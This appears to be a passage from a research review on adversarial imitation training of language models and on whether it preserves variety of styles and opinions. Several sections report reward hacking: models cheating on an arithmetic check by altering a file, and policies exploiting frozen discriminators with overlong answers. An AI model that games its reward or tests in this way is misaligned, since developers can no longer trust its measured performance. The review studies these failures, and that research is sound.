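Several things could explain this. Cheating rose briefly around the thirtieth training step, and Damani and colleagues think the discriminator then learned to treat it as a sign of machine authorship. Half of the policy answers in the discriminator's training data came from a store covering the whole run, so answers from that brief rise could have kept the score for cheating low long afterwards. The model may also have altered the file differently from o4-mini, which would have made its cheating easy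 to detect. Once only 1 percent of answers involve cheating, 92 percent of groups of eight contain none, so even a high score for cheating could rarely have reinforced it.

These mechanisms don't depend on cheating being wrong, so they could also remove a minority position on a policy question if the model overused it early in training. However, the fine-tuned starting model also cheated little, so it's unclear how much of the drop in cheating occurred during adversarial training.

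How the rewards were combined mattered here too. When Damani and colleagues added the judge's and discriminator's rewards instead of multiplying them, the pressure against cheating was weaker in the arithmetic task, because an answer the discriminator had flagged as cheating still earned the reward for passing the check. Results on the bug-fixing task changed little.

### Comparison with KL penalties

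Developers often try to preserve a model's range with a KL penalty, so Damani and colleagues tested whether RLVR with such a penalty could match the combined method. They tried strengths of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. A stronger penalty kept the stories closer to human ones but limited the win rate, and even the strongest didn't bring them as close as the combined method did. In the arithmetic task, the model cheated more than 96 percent of the time at every strength.

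Their explanation is that the penalty applies to individual words, while style is a property of the whole text. This can't be the full explanation, because the KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts equals the sum of the average divergences at each word. A simpler explanation is that the penalties were small compared with the reward. Suppose the starting model writes ominous stories 10 percent of the time. Making every story ominous adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the divergence. With a penalty strength of 0.01, this lowers the training objective by 0.023, so the change is a net gain if it raises the judge's approval rate by more than 2.3 percentage points.

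Cheating raised the reward even more relative to the penalty. If the starting model cheated 1 percent of the time, cheating every time would add a penalty of about 0.046 at the strongest setting, while the reward would rise from about 0.2 to nearly 1. The penalty would have to be about 17 times as strong to cancel the gain. The experiment therefore shows that penalties of a common size don't protect variety. It doesn't show how a much stronger penalty would perform, though the story results suggest that it would also prevent much of the improvement in quality.

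### Imitating a stronger model

Developers also use adversarial imitation to train a small model on the answers of a larger one. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call their version generative adversarial distillation. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning, each student answered chat prompts, and a discriminator compared its answers with the teacher's.

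The paper by Chi and colleagues contains the clearest statement that adversarial training narrows a model. In a toy test, the teacher was a mixture of several bell curves over the numbers 0 to 9, and the student was a single bell curve. Supervised training spread the student over all the numbers, while adversarial training concentrated it on the part of the mixture it could reach. Chi and colleagues consider this mode-seeking an advantage and suggest it explains why the method works well on language models.

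The form of the discriminator makes the toy result unsurprising. It learns to give the teacher's answer a higher score than the student's. If p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's, the best score for an answer y is

log(p(y)/q(y)) + a constant

The student's update depends only on how each answer compares with the others in its group, so the constant has no effect and this reward reduces the reverse KL divergence. A single bell curve can't match a mixture with several peaks, and reverse KL then favours fitting some of the peaks well.

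A language model can match any split of positions on a contested question, so the toy result doesn't transfer directly to views. It may transfer to answers that the student lacks the skill to write. Suppose the teacher explains half of its mathematical results with a formal proof and half with an informal sketch. A small student's proofs might contain errors that distinguish them from the teacher's, while its sketches pass for the teacher's. The student would then get more reward by always giving sketches. Stating a minority position usually takes no more skill than stating the majority one, so this mechanism is more likely to narrow the range of difficult styles than the range of views.

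Chi and colleagues didn't measure variety in the language models themselves. They had GPT-4o rate the answers and reported the answers' average length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The table gives the results for the largest student on held-out prompts from the chat dataset used in training and on Dolly, a separate set of instructions.

| Model | Chat: score | Chat: length | Dolly: score | Dolly: length |
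|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 51.7 | 329 | 49.8 | 149 |
| Student before training | 50.0 | 322 | 49.1 | 202 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.6 | 319 | 48.2 | 151 |
| Adversarial distillation | 52.1 | 439 | 50.4 | 263 |

The adversarial student got the best scores, slightly above the teacher's. Human evaluators also preferred adversarial students more than half the time in almost all comparisons. But the supervised student was much closer to the teacher in answer length, the one simple property for which the teacher's average is known. The adversarial student's answers to the Dolly prompts were 77 percent longer than the teacher's.

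Chi and colleagues attribute the longer answers to the student keeping its original habits. That explanation fits this student poorly, since its chat answers averaged 322 tokens before training. The evaluation may have favoured length, because GPT-4o's instructions listed level of detail among the things to rate, and Chi and colleagues used GPT-4o scores to choose which version of each model to keep, subject to an acceptable length. The student's success didn't come from matching the teacher's distribution. The supervised student also shared more short word sequences with the teacher but scored lower. Chi and colleagues conclude that the supervised student had memorized local phrasing, while the adversarial student had picked up the teacher's overall style.

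They also trained a discriminator on the answers of a fine-tuned student, froze it, and optimized the student against it. After about 300 steps the student was exploiting the score with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning. This supports the prediction that a policy will go to an extreme when the discriminator is frozen. But length is only one such extreme, and the comparison doesn't measure how many kinds of answer survived with either discriminator.

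In theory, a larger discriminator can detect more kinds of missing answer. But when Chi and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, the student's chat score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. A 7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 50.8 to 50.5 with a 14-billion-parameter discriminator. They recommend using a student and discriminator of equal size. Developers who tune for quality therefore have a reason to avoid the larger discriminators that might protect variety best.

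### Repeated wording in summaries and arithmetic

Wulfmeier and colleagues measured variety, but only in wording. They compared likelihood training with GAIL, Ho and Ermon's adversarial method adapted to text, and with IQLearn, a non-adversarial method. The tasks were news summaries and school mathematics problems, and for each model they plotted the quality of its answers against Self-BLEU.

IQLearn has no discriminator. It treats a language model's scores for each possible next word as estimates of future reward. It adds a term to the likelihood loss that penalizes the model when its preference for a word doesn't match the change in estimated value from one word to the next. This makes each word's training depend on the rest of the sequence. The main version needs only expert text, so the model doesn't have to generate answers during training.

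The evidence of a gain in variety is stronger for IQLearn than for GAIL. On the mathematics and summary tasks, Wulfmeier and colleagues report small improvements in quality for imitation methods based on reinforcement learning, and a larger gain in variety for IQLearn over likelihood training. They make no comparable claim for GAIL. When they added the model's own samples to IQLearn's training, variety rose considerably but quality barely changed. Training on a model's own answers can therefore increase variety in wording without an adversary.

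GAIL had to start from a model already fitted to the data by likelihood training. On summaries, it did considerably better with the likelihood loss added to its own; without it, the model often wrote until it reached the maximum length. Any variety in GAIL's summaries therefore comes from a mixture of adversarial and likelihood training, as it did in TextGAIL. On PaLM 2, a newer family of models, Wulfmeier and colleagues found GAIL very difficult to stabilize, so those experiments compared only IQLearn and likelihood training.

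On summaries, directly rewarding entropy with a bonus weighted at 0.1 ruined the output of the large models trained by likelihood and by GAIL. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that optimizing entropy over complete answers is better than encouraging uncertainty at each word. Larger models also did better on the tasks, but their outputs were more repetitive, so a difference in variety between models of different sizes could come from scale rather than the training method.

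Self-BLEU is a weak measure of how much views vary, for the reasons given earlier. These tasks also leave little room for different views, because a mathematics problem has one correct answer and a summary should report what its article says. Lower repetition on the mathematics task could come from different solution methods or just from different phrasing.

### Meetings with one recorded outcome

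Meetings are a more promising place to look for a range of positions, since participants often disagree. In *GLARE*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to continue transcripts of real meetings, including city council sessions and parliamentary committees. The model received the start of a transcript and a question about what would happen next, then wrote the following turns for all the speakers. A discriminator learned to rank the real continuation above several written by the model.

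Human evaluators saw pairs of continuations and chose the more useful or the more human-like. The table shows each system's average win rate against the other four, counting the real continuations as a system.

| Training | Usefulness | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial (GLARE) | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Evaluators still preferred real continuations more often than GLARE's, which they chose in 28 percent of comparisons for usefulness and 17 percent for human-likeness. Huang and colleagues report no measure of variety. They recognize that a meeting can reasonably continue in several ways, such as a council either postponing a disputed item or approving an uncontested part of it separately, but each transcript records only one outcome.

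Their evaluation of human-likeness may even favour a narrow model. Evaluators knew the general direction of the real continuation and were told to prefer the answer that fitted it better. Suppose meetings like a given one end in approval 60 percent of the time, postponement 30 percent and rejection 10 percent. A model that always predicts approval matches the record 60 percent of the time, while a model that reproduces the real proportions matches it only 46 percent of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). The second model would therefore tend to lose, even though it has the right range of outcomes. The evaluation also allowed for plausible alternatives, so the penalty is smaller than these figures imply, but it still counts against a model that reproduces the real variety.

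Huang and colleagues also tried a frozen discriminator and a fixed reward model, and training failed to converge reliably with either. With the frozen discriminator, the model's continuations came to score far above the real ones. The scores stayed closer together when the discriminator kept learning. This agrees with the result from distillation, but again neither set-up included a measure of variety. They made the discriminator smaller than the policy, at 3 billion parameters against 7 billion, because they worried that a larger one would learn to tell the model's continuations from the real ones too quickly.

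Researchers could use the meeting data to test this directly. They could generate a hundred continuations from the same point in a council meeting, record whether each ends in approval, postponement or rejection, and compare the shares before and after adversarial training. They could also count how often a continuation includes a dissenting speaker. A single transcript wouldn't give the correct shares for that meeting, but the comparison would show whether the training had removed outcomes the model used to produce.

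### Rewarding variety without a discriminator

A discriminator isn't the only way to compare a model's answers with the demonstrations. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, introduced energy-based fine-tuning, which uses a frozen copy of the starting model to turn each answer into a long list of numbers, its features. Training then tries to make the average features of the model's answers equal those of the reference answers. The reward for an answer has two parts:

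reward = 2 × (similarity to the reference answer) − 2 × (average similarity to the model's other answers)

Here the similarity of two answers is the sum of the products of their corresponding feature values. The subtracted part directly discourages repetition, because it compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

For example, suppose the features only record whether an answer is A, B or C, and the experts split 60/30/10 while the model splits 98/1/1. The reward for each kind of answer, averaged over the experts' answers, is twice the difference between the experts' share and the model's. That gives −0.76 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.18 for C, so training moves probability from A to B and C. Every reward is zero when the shares match.

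The frozen network doesn't cause the runaway optimization that a frozen discriminator does, because the subtracted part of the reward changes with the model. If A becomes too common, its reward falls even though the features stay the same. But the pressure to restore rare views is weaker than in adversarial training. If the model has lost a view that 1 percent of experts hold, that view earns a reward of only 0.02 in this simple case, compared with zero for a view whose share is right. The best discriminator would give the lost view a score of 1, compared with one half for a view whose share is right.

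With one demonstration per prompt, this method also relies on the model generalizing across similar prompts to preserve the variety of responses to each one. Equal averages don't guarantee equal distributions. If one feature measured support for a proposal from −1 to 1 and the experts were evenly split between the extremes, a model that always took a neutral position would match their average. Jelassi and colleagues argue that a rich enough set of features prevents such mistakes, and they hypothesize that features from the middle layers of a language model are nearly rich enough.

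They tested the method on programming and translation. In the main programming experiment, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, it did better than both supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on all four measures they plotted:

- accuracy when the model gives its most likely answer;
- the chance that at least one of 16 samples is correct;
- how well the model predicts held-out reference answers;
- how closely its average features match those of the references.

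RLVR improved accuracy but made the last two measures worse than before training. This fits the narrowing that Damani and colleagues found in stories generated after RLVR, though the domain and measures differ.

The 16-sample measure reflects within-prompt variety to some extent. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving each problem per attempt will solve about 81 percent of problems in 16 attempts, while a model that always solves the same 10 percent and never solves the rest will stay at 10 percent. But the measure also rises when every sample becomes more accurate, so it can't isolate variety. Predicting held-out answers is a better test for missing kinds of answer because it heavily penalizes a model for giving very low probability to answers that occur in the data, which is also why forward KL is mode-covering.

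### Results by measure

None of these experiments measured opinions. The table lists the comparisons most relevant to variety or to matching the demonstrations, with the non-adversarial methods marked.

| Study | Method | Baseline | Measure | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Judge and discriminator (VARL) | RLVR | Entropy of 15 story features; distance from human stories | More varied and closer to human stories |
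| Damani and colleagues | Discriminator only | Supervised fine-tuning | Distance from human stories | Closer to human stories |
| Damani and colleagues | Judge and discriminator (VARL) | The demonstrations | Share of answers that cheat | Down from 10% to 1% |
| Chi and colleagues | Adversarial distillation | Supervised fine-tuning | Spread over ten numbers in a toy test | Narrower |
| Wulfmeier and colleagues | GAIL | Likelihood training | Self-BLEU | No specific gain claimed |
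| Wulfmeier and colleagues | IQLearn (non-adversarial) | Likelihood training | Self-BLEU | More varied wording |
| Huang and colleagues | GLARE | Supervised fine-tuning | No variety measure | Unknown |
| Jelassi and colleagues | Energy-based fine-tuning (non-adversarial) | Supervised fine-tuning and RLVR | Match of average features | Closer to the reference answers |

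## What a discriminator notices and what it misses

Adversarial training can preserve only the kinds of variety that the discriminator can detect. If the policy stops giving some kind of answer and the discriminator's scores don't change, nothing in the reward pushes the policy to bring it back. Several research groups have inspected their discriminators or removed parts of the training set-up to see what stopped working. They found that the discriminators responded to length, format and correctness, but none of them checked whether the discriminators also responded to opinions.

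### A discriminator with eight features

Most discriminators are neural networks whose scores are hard to explain. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, built one that is easy to inspect. Their method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from a fixed language model;
- the answer's length;
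- the proportions of five topics, which a program derives from patterns of word use.

The discriminator is a logistic regression. It takes a weighted sum of 44 terms (these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products) and converts it into a probability that the answer is a demonstration. Wiliński and colleagues prove that the discriminator can do no better than chance exactly when the average of every term is the same for the experts and the policy, even if their answers differ in other ways.

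Even a listed feature is only partly protected. Suppose one feature measured support for a proposal from −1 to 1, and the experts were 80 percent neutral with 10 percent at each extreme. A policy that was mildly in favour half the time (0.45) and mildly against the other half (−0.45) would have the same average (0) and the same average square (about 0.2). It would pass on this feature without taking a position that any expert took. *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning* (2017) describes the general case, in which training against a discriminator of limited capacity matches certain averages of two distributions but not the distributions themselves.

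### Longer and longer answers

In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations by answering 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children. Wiliński and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy, a small chat model called Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on these demonstrations. They then trained it against either a frozen discriminator or one they kept refitting to the policy's latest answers.

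They tracked each discriminator's AUC, the probability that it scores a random expert answer higher than a random policy answer. A perfect discriminator has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. Below 0.5, the discriminator usually scores the policy's answer higher than the expert's.

| Discriminator | Mean length at start | Mean length at end | AUC near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
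| Frozen | 574 tokens | 1,480 tokens | 0.076 |
| Refitted | 553 tokens | 648 tokens | 0.54 |

The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. Under the frozen discriminator, the policy's answers grew to almost three times that length and outscored the experts' in about 92 percent of pairs. This happened because both the adult and the child discriminator had large positive weights on length. Those weights were harmless while all the answers were similar in length, but they rewarded the policy for writing far longer ones.

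The exploit also hurt quality. An automated judge preferred the frozen-discriminator policy to the original chat model in 58 percent of decided comparisons, compared with 79 percent for fine-tuning alone and 86 percent with refitting. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the two schedules did about equally well, at 84 and 85 percent, but the reward then placed no direct limit on length. The runaway growth didn't occur when training began from the original chat model.

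This agrees with the frozen-discriminator result in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, and PARED helps explain why it happens. Refitting corrected the length because length was one of the eight numbers, but it could not have corrected a drift in something those numbers didn't measure.

### How well the features matched

Wiliński and colleagues also measured how far the policy's answers were from the demonstrations on the eight features, using a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. Each run had its own set of topics, so the distances are comparable only within a row.

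| Model and prompts | Starting point | Distance, start to end | AUC, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, adult and child prompts | Chat model | 0.065 to 0.020 | 0.83 to 0.68 |
| Qwen, general prompts | Chat model | 0.028 to 0.006 | 0.72 to 0.64 |
| Gemma, adult and child prompts | Chat model | 0.154 to 0.138 | 0.81 to 0.80 |
| Qwen, adult and child prompts | Fine-tuned | 0.008 to 0.024 | 0.52 to 0.54 |
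| Gemma, adult and child prompts | Fine-tuned | 0.005 to 0.008 | 0.53 to 0.52 |
| Qwen, general prompts | Fine-tuned | 0.007 to 0.011 | 0.61 to 0.58 |

When adversarial training started from the chat models, the distance to the demonstrations fell by 69 and 78 percent for Qwen but by only 10 percent for Gemma. When it started from the fine-tuned models, which were already close to the demonstrations, it moved the policy further away in all three runs. In the first of these runs, the distance tripled while the AUC barely moved, so the discriminator detected little of the drift, even though the drift was in its own features. This may be because the discriminator can test only averages, squares and products. It may also be because half of its fitting weight stayed on answers from before training, which slows its response to new ones.

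The judged win rate rose from 79 to 86 percent in the same run. A developer who watched only the win rate and the AUC would have concluded that the policy had become better at imitating the experts.

### What RARO's critic compares

RARO, the method of Cai and colleagues, has a more capable discriminator, a critic that reasons about the expert's and the policy's answers before choosing one or calling a tie. It can still detect only differences that appear in its input, and in the mathematics tasks it receives only the final answers, not the policy's reasoning. In one published example, the critic solves an integral itself, gets π and picks the answer that matches. A policy that solved every problem by one method would therefore earn the same reward as a policy that used five, if both were right equally often.

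Ties have a similar effect. The critic eventually labeled about 70 percent of comparisons as ties, and the policy gets the same reward for every tie, whatever kind of answer it gives. If the critic treated every reasonable position on a contested question as a tie, the policy could settle on any one of them.

The critic also relies on the replay buffer, a store of past answers that supplies half of its training comparisons and damps the policy's cycling between tricks. When Cai and colleagues removed the buffer, the critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually labeled every comparison a tie, which stopped the policy from learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 41.3 to 35.4 percent, about the level of ordinary fine-tuning (35.7 percent). The experiment didn't measure how many kinds of answer the policy gave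 at each stage of the cycle.

Training was less stable on poetry than on mathematics. The rewards of the policy and the critic rose and fell, and so did the validation score, although it trended upward overall. Cai and colleagues ask whether such swings reflect real ambiguity in the task, such as "multiple equally valid poetic styles", or a harmful instability. They also report that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training.

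If the critic judged only where a text came from, having several equally valid styles would not by itself make the rewards swing. But a critic that judges quality may slightly prefer one of two equally good styles, and nothing stops that preference from drifting. The policy would then follow it from one style to the next. Cai and colleagues keep the version of the model with the best validation score, so they might keep whichever style was dominant at that point in training.

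Researchers could settle the question by saving the policy at several points in the cycle, generating a hundred poems from each version for the same few prompts, and sorting the poems by style. A policy that had learned the poets' range would show several styles at every point, while a cycling policy would show mostly one style at a time, and a different one at each point.

### When the reward learns style

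A discriminator that detects style well may detect little else. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a discriminator trained with all expert text labelled positive and all policy text labelled negative learns to recognize the experts' style instead of good reasoning.

They changed the labels to prevent this. A solution by the policy also counts as positive if its final answer agrees with the expert's. Copies of expert solutions with deliberate errors, such as altered numbers, count as negative. The positives then include the policy's style and the negatives include the experts' style, so style no longer reveals the label.

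A 3-billion-parameter model solved 31 percent of school mathematics problems with the ordinary labels and 56 percent with the agreement rule. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and to 0.54 with the corrupted copies added. The correlation between reward and format fell from 0.28 to 0.11, which implies that the ordinary discriminator was partly rewarding format.

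The new labels are an improvement for questions with one right answer, but they weaken the pressure to match the experts' mix of styles, and on contested questions they would work against minority positions. Suppose experts split 60/30/10 over positions A, B and C, and a randomly chosen expert writes the demonstration for each question. An answer that takes position A then agrees with the demonstration 60 percent of the time, and one that takes position C only 10 percent. With equal amounts of expert and policy text and no corrupted copies, the three positions earn equal rewards only when the policy's shares are about 82/15/3. With eight policy answers per demonstration, the number that Fanconi and colleagues sampled, those shares become about 95/4/1.

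### Same tone, same length, different opinions

A discriminator fails most completely when its features omit opinions altogether. Suppose it receives only an essay's tone and length. Experts on a city driving charge split 60/30/10 over three positions, and in each camp 70 percent of essays are calm, 30 percent are heated, and half of each kind are long. One model reproduces all of this. Another matches the tone and length but always argues for position A, yet it gives the discriminator the same distribution of inputs as the first.

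| | A / B / C | Calm, short | Calm, long | Heated, short | Heated, long | Best discriminator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60 / 30 / 10 | 35% | 35% | 15% | 15% | 0.5 |
| Full-range model | 60 / 30 / 10 | 35% | 35% | 15% | 15% | 0.5 |
| Majority-only model | 100 / 0 / 0 | 35% | 35% | 15% | 15% | 0.5 |

The discriminator gives every essay a score of 0.5, whichever model wrote it. Retraining it, making it larger, or giving it more demonstrations doesn't help, because nothing it receives distinguishes the two models.

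The reward doesn't push the full-range model towards A either, so the model's mix of positions depends on other pressures. Suppose a judge approves essays for A two percentage points more often than essays for the other positions, and the developers multiply the judge's verdict by the discriminator's score, as Damani and colleagues did. With a KL penalty of strength 0.01 that ties the policy to the experts' shares, the best policy is about 80/15/5. The two-point bias halves the share of both minority positions, and the discriminator does not counteract it.

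Opinions often correlate with other features, such as tone, but this helps preserve minority opinions less than one might hope. Suppose supporters of C write heated essays 80 percent of the time and everyone else does so 10 percent of the time, so that 17 percent of expert essays are heated. A model that argues only for A, in the usual tone of A's supporters, writes heated essays only 10 percent of the time. The discriminator therefore scores heated essays higher, at 0.63 against 0.48 for calm ones. But the policy can get the higher score by arguing for A more angrily, so training would restore the lost minority's tone without its opinion.

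### Would the full text be enough?

One answer is to give the discriminator the whole text, so that no feature is left out. Current models read well enough to make this plausible. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked 72 models who had written a document's prose and, separately, who had come up with its ideas (its claims, events and organization). On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 was 94 percent accurate on prose and 97 percent on ideas. Cost is not a major obstacle, since GPT-6.1 Sol can judge 1,000 documents for about $27.

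However, a model used in this way is a frozen discriminator unless someone keeps retraining it. It is also easier to recognize a machine's ideas in one essay than to notice that a whole body of essays lacks a position. An essay arguing for the majority position looks normal by itself because most experts write essays like it.

A retrained discriminator that reads the full text can also use cues that are easier to detect than opinion. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a linear classifier using word frequencies could identify which chat model wrote a response 85.5 percent of the time, and that shuffling the words made little difference to the accuracy of more powerful classifiers. Networks tend to learn the easier cues. When several cues predicted the label equally well in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), image classifiers relied on the simplest, for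 instance colour rather than orientation. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that networks can over-rely on an easily extracted feature even when another predicts the label better. Language-model rewards also favour surface cues, among which *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, verbosity and confident phrasing. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator full stories, it relied on length.

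Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to estimate when a network will move on to a harder cue. They treat learning as compression, in which the preferred rule has the lowest total cost:

cost = bits needed to describe the rule + number of examples × extra bits per example from imperfect predictions

A complicated rule is worth using only when there are enough examples to make up for its added complexity, which stays the same however many examples there are. On images of digits that also had a misleading colour and a watermark, networks switched cues broadly as the theory predicted.

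The same calculation applies to a policy that has lost position C and splits 60/40/0 where the experts split 60/30/10. The table shows how much information an essay's position adds about who wrote it, beyond what the discriminator gets from the wording. The last column is based on the assumption that learning to read positions takes 10,000 bits, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| How often wording reveals the source | Bits added by position, per essay | Essays needed to repay the cost |
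|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.055 | 180,000 |
| 95% | 0.015 | 650,000 |
| 99% | 0.004 | 2.4 million |

The more accurately a discriminator can classify text by its wording, the less it gains from also using the opinions expressed. Training it on more data might not make it use opinions either. In the digit experiment, the cue that needed the most data was the watermark, a set of arbitrary patterns that the network had to memorize. With enough data, a text discriminator could similarly learn subtle patterns in the policy's prose.

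Two considerations favour the full-text discriminator. First, pretraining lowers the fixed number of bits needed to learn to recognise an essay's position, because a language model can already tell an essay for a driving charge from one against it. If that number were 100, the figures in the last column would be a hundred times smaller, and an ordinary dataset could meet them. Second, the policy learns to remove whatever cue the discriminator is using, so as training goes on, wording should become less informative and position relatively more useful.

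It is doubtful that this goes far in practice. In PARED, the discriminator had only eight features, and the policies that started from chat models were still distinguishable on them after 1,250 steps. Full text offers many more cues to work through before position becomes the most useful one left. Pretraining also doesn't guarantee that a discriminator will attend to content. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon recognized a model's ideas in 91 percent of documents that a model had also written, but in only 30 percent of those that a person had retold in their own words. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized them in 98 percent of the retold documents, so the strongest models may be able to separate ideas from wording, but the discriminators in published training experiments have been far smaller.

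Developers can also influence which cues a network uses. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) shifted an image classifier's preference between cues by changing its activation functions, the simple formulas applied inside each layer. For opinions, a more direct method is to make the position one of the features. If PARED's discriminator also received three yes-or-no features for positions A, B and C, the policy could reduce it to chance only by matching the experts' share of each position. Adding the products of these features with tone would also require the policy to express each position in a heated tone as often as the experts do.

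This protects only the positions that the developers think to list. A fourth position that they file under "other" could disappear unnoticed if something else filed there took its place. It also relies on a program that sorts essays correctly even as training pushes the policy to exploit the program's mistakes, for example by announcing support for B in the first line and then arguing for A.

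## Sameness observed in released language models

Released language models give very similar answers to many open-ended requests, and much of the variety is lost when developers turn a raw model into an assistant. These findings provide a baseline for adversarial imitation to improve on, because they show how narrow models become without it. They don't show how adversarial imitation itself affects variety, because developers trained most of these models by other methods or never disclosed how they trained them.

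### Repetition within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) published the best-known measurements in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended queries that people had put to a chatbot and chose 100 as a test set. They tested more than 70 models, and the main results cover 25. Each model answered each query 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and with only the least likely words excluded.

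Jiang and colleagues compared answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. For 79 percent of model-query pairs, the model's answers to the query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

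Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Two Qwen models answered a request for a motto with the same nine words, although a match is less surprising between models from the same developer. For each query, Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 answers that most resembled one another, which came from about eight different models on average.

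Even at a temperature of 2 with min-p, a sampling rule meant to increase variety, 61.2 percent of pairs of answers to the same query had a similarity above 0.8.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these results and found several of the conclusions too strong. It started with the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had plotted the answers in two dimensions and seen two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

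Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 mostly newer models and had a language model record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent. A sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and more than 30 other images also appeared. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some answers offered several metaphors. Of 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2 percent used a river and 3.3 percent used weaving.

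The two-group description was therefore wrong, but the corrected one is not much more reassuring. Most of the rare images came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors in one answer. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1 percent used the river, and the effective number of images was 1.86. Of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, including love, travel and food, time produced the least variety within each model.

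Their more general criticism concerns the 0.8 threshold. Two answers to the same query share a subject, a language and usually a length, so they will look more alike than answers to unrelated queries do, even if their ideas differ. A fairer comparison is with pairs of answers that give different ideas in response to the same query, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of them passed 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified different ideas. The 61.2 percent that Jiang and colleagues found is two to three times as high, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

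The count of eight models is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human writers. The 50 most similar answers would all come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answers, and from about 22 models if it made no difference which model wrote an answer.

### Comparisons with people

*Artificial Hivemind* has no human answers to compare with the models' answers, which is its largest gap. People have compared time to a river since antiquity. If 80 percent of people would still do so, a model that does so 80 percent of the time matches the human distribution and has lost no variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the crowd workers had used a language model.

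In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to a broad set of models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, even after controlling for the structure of the answers. Because people and models took the same tests, this makes it harder to attribute the models' sameness to the shared questions. But these tests measure inventiveness, and a model could be less inventive than people without favouring one side of a dispute.

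Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether a user or developer can recover variety by changing the prompt. They tried five rewordings, one of which told the model to work out what most models would write and then do something else. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance, and the proportion of answers that fitted no clear idea roughly doubled. They didn't measure the quality of the answers.

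That is enough to reject the conclusion they quote from Jiang and colleagues, that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Another version of *Artificial Hivemind* more cautiously presents training as one part of a broader approach, and describes the unrelated answers as a guide to the scale of the scores rather than a matched baseline. Both versions report the same main similarity figures.

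Three findings still hold after the critique. Models strongly favour one metaphor for time, answers to the same query exceed a similarity of 0.8 more often than they would if they expressed different ideas, and newer models repeat themselves about as much as older ones did. Schaeffer and colleagues support the last finding with an average within-model similarity of 0.805 across the 15 models they tested.

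### Whether models are growing more alike

How much a model repeats itself and how much it resembles other models can change in opposite directions. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026, and found that answers from different providers' models had become more similar. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between their answers (1 minus the similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 queries from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Each model answered each prompt once, so the study couldn't measure how much any model repeated itself.

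Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, reached a different conclusion by using 25 measures instead of one. They followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026, collecting at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 prompts. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly.

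Qiu and colleagues also found that the embedding distance between models fell, by 10 percent. But when they matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6 percent. Models also came to differ more in vocabulary and in how they end an answer, while their use of bulleted lists became more alike. The claim that models are converging in what they say relies on embeddings of whole answers, which correlated less strongly with human raters' judgments of meaning (0.42) than sentence matching did (0.61).

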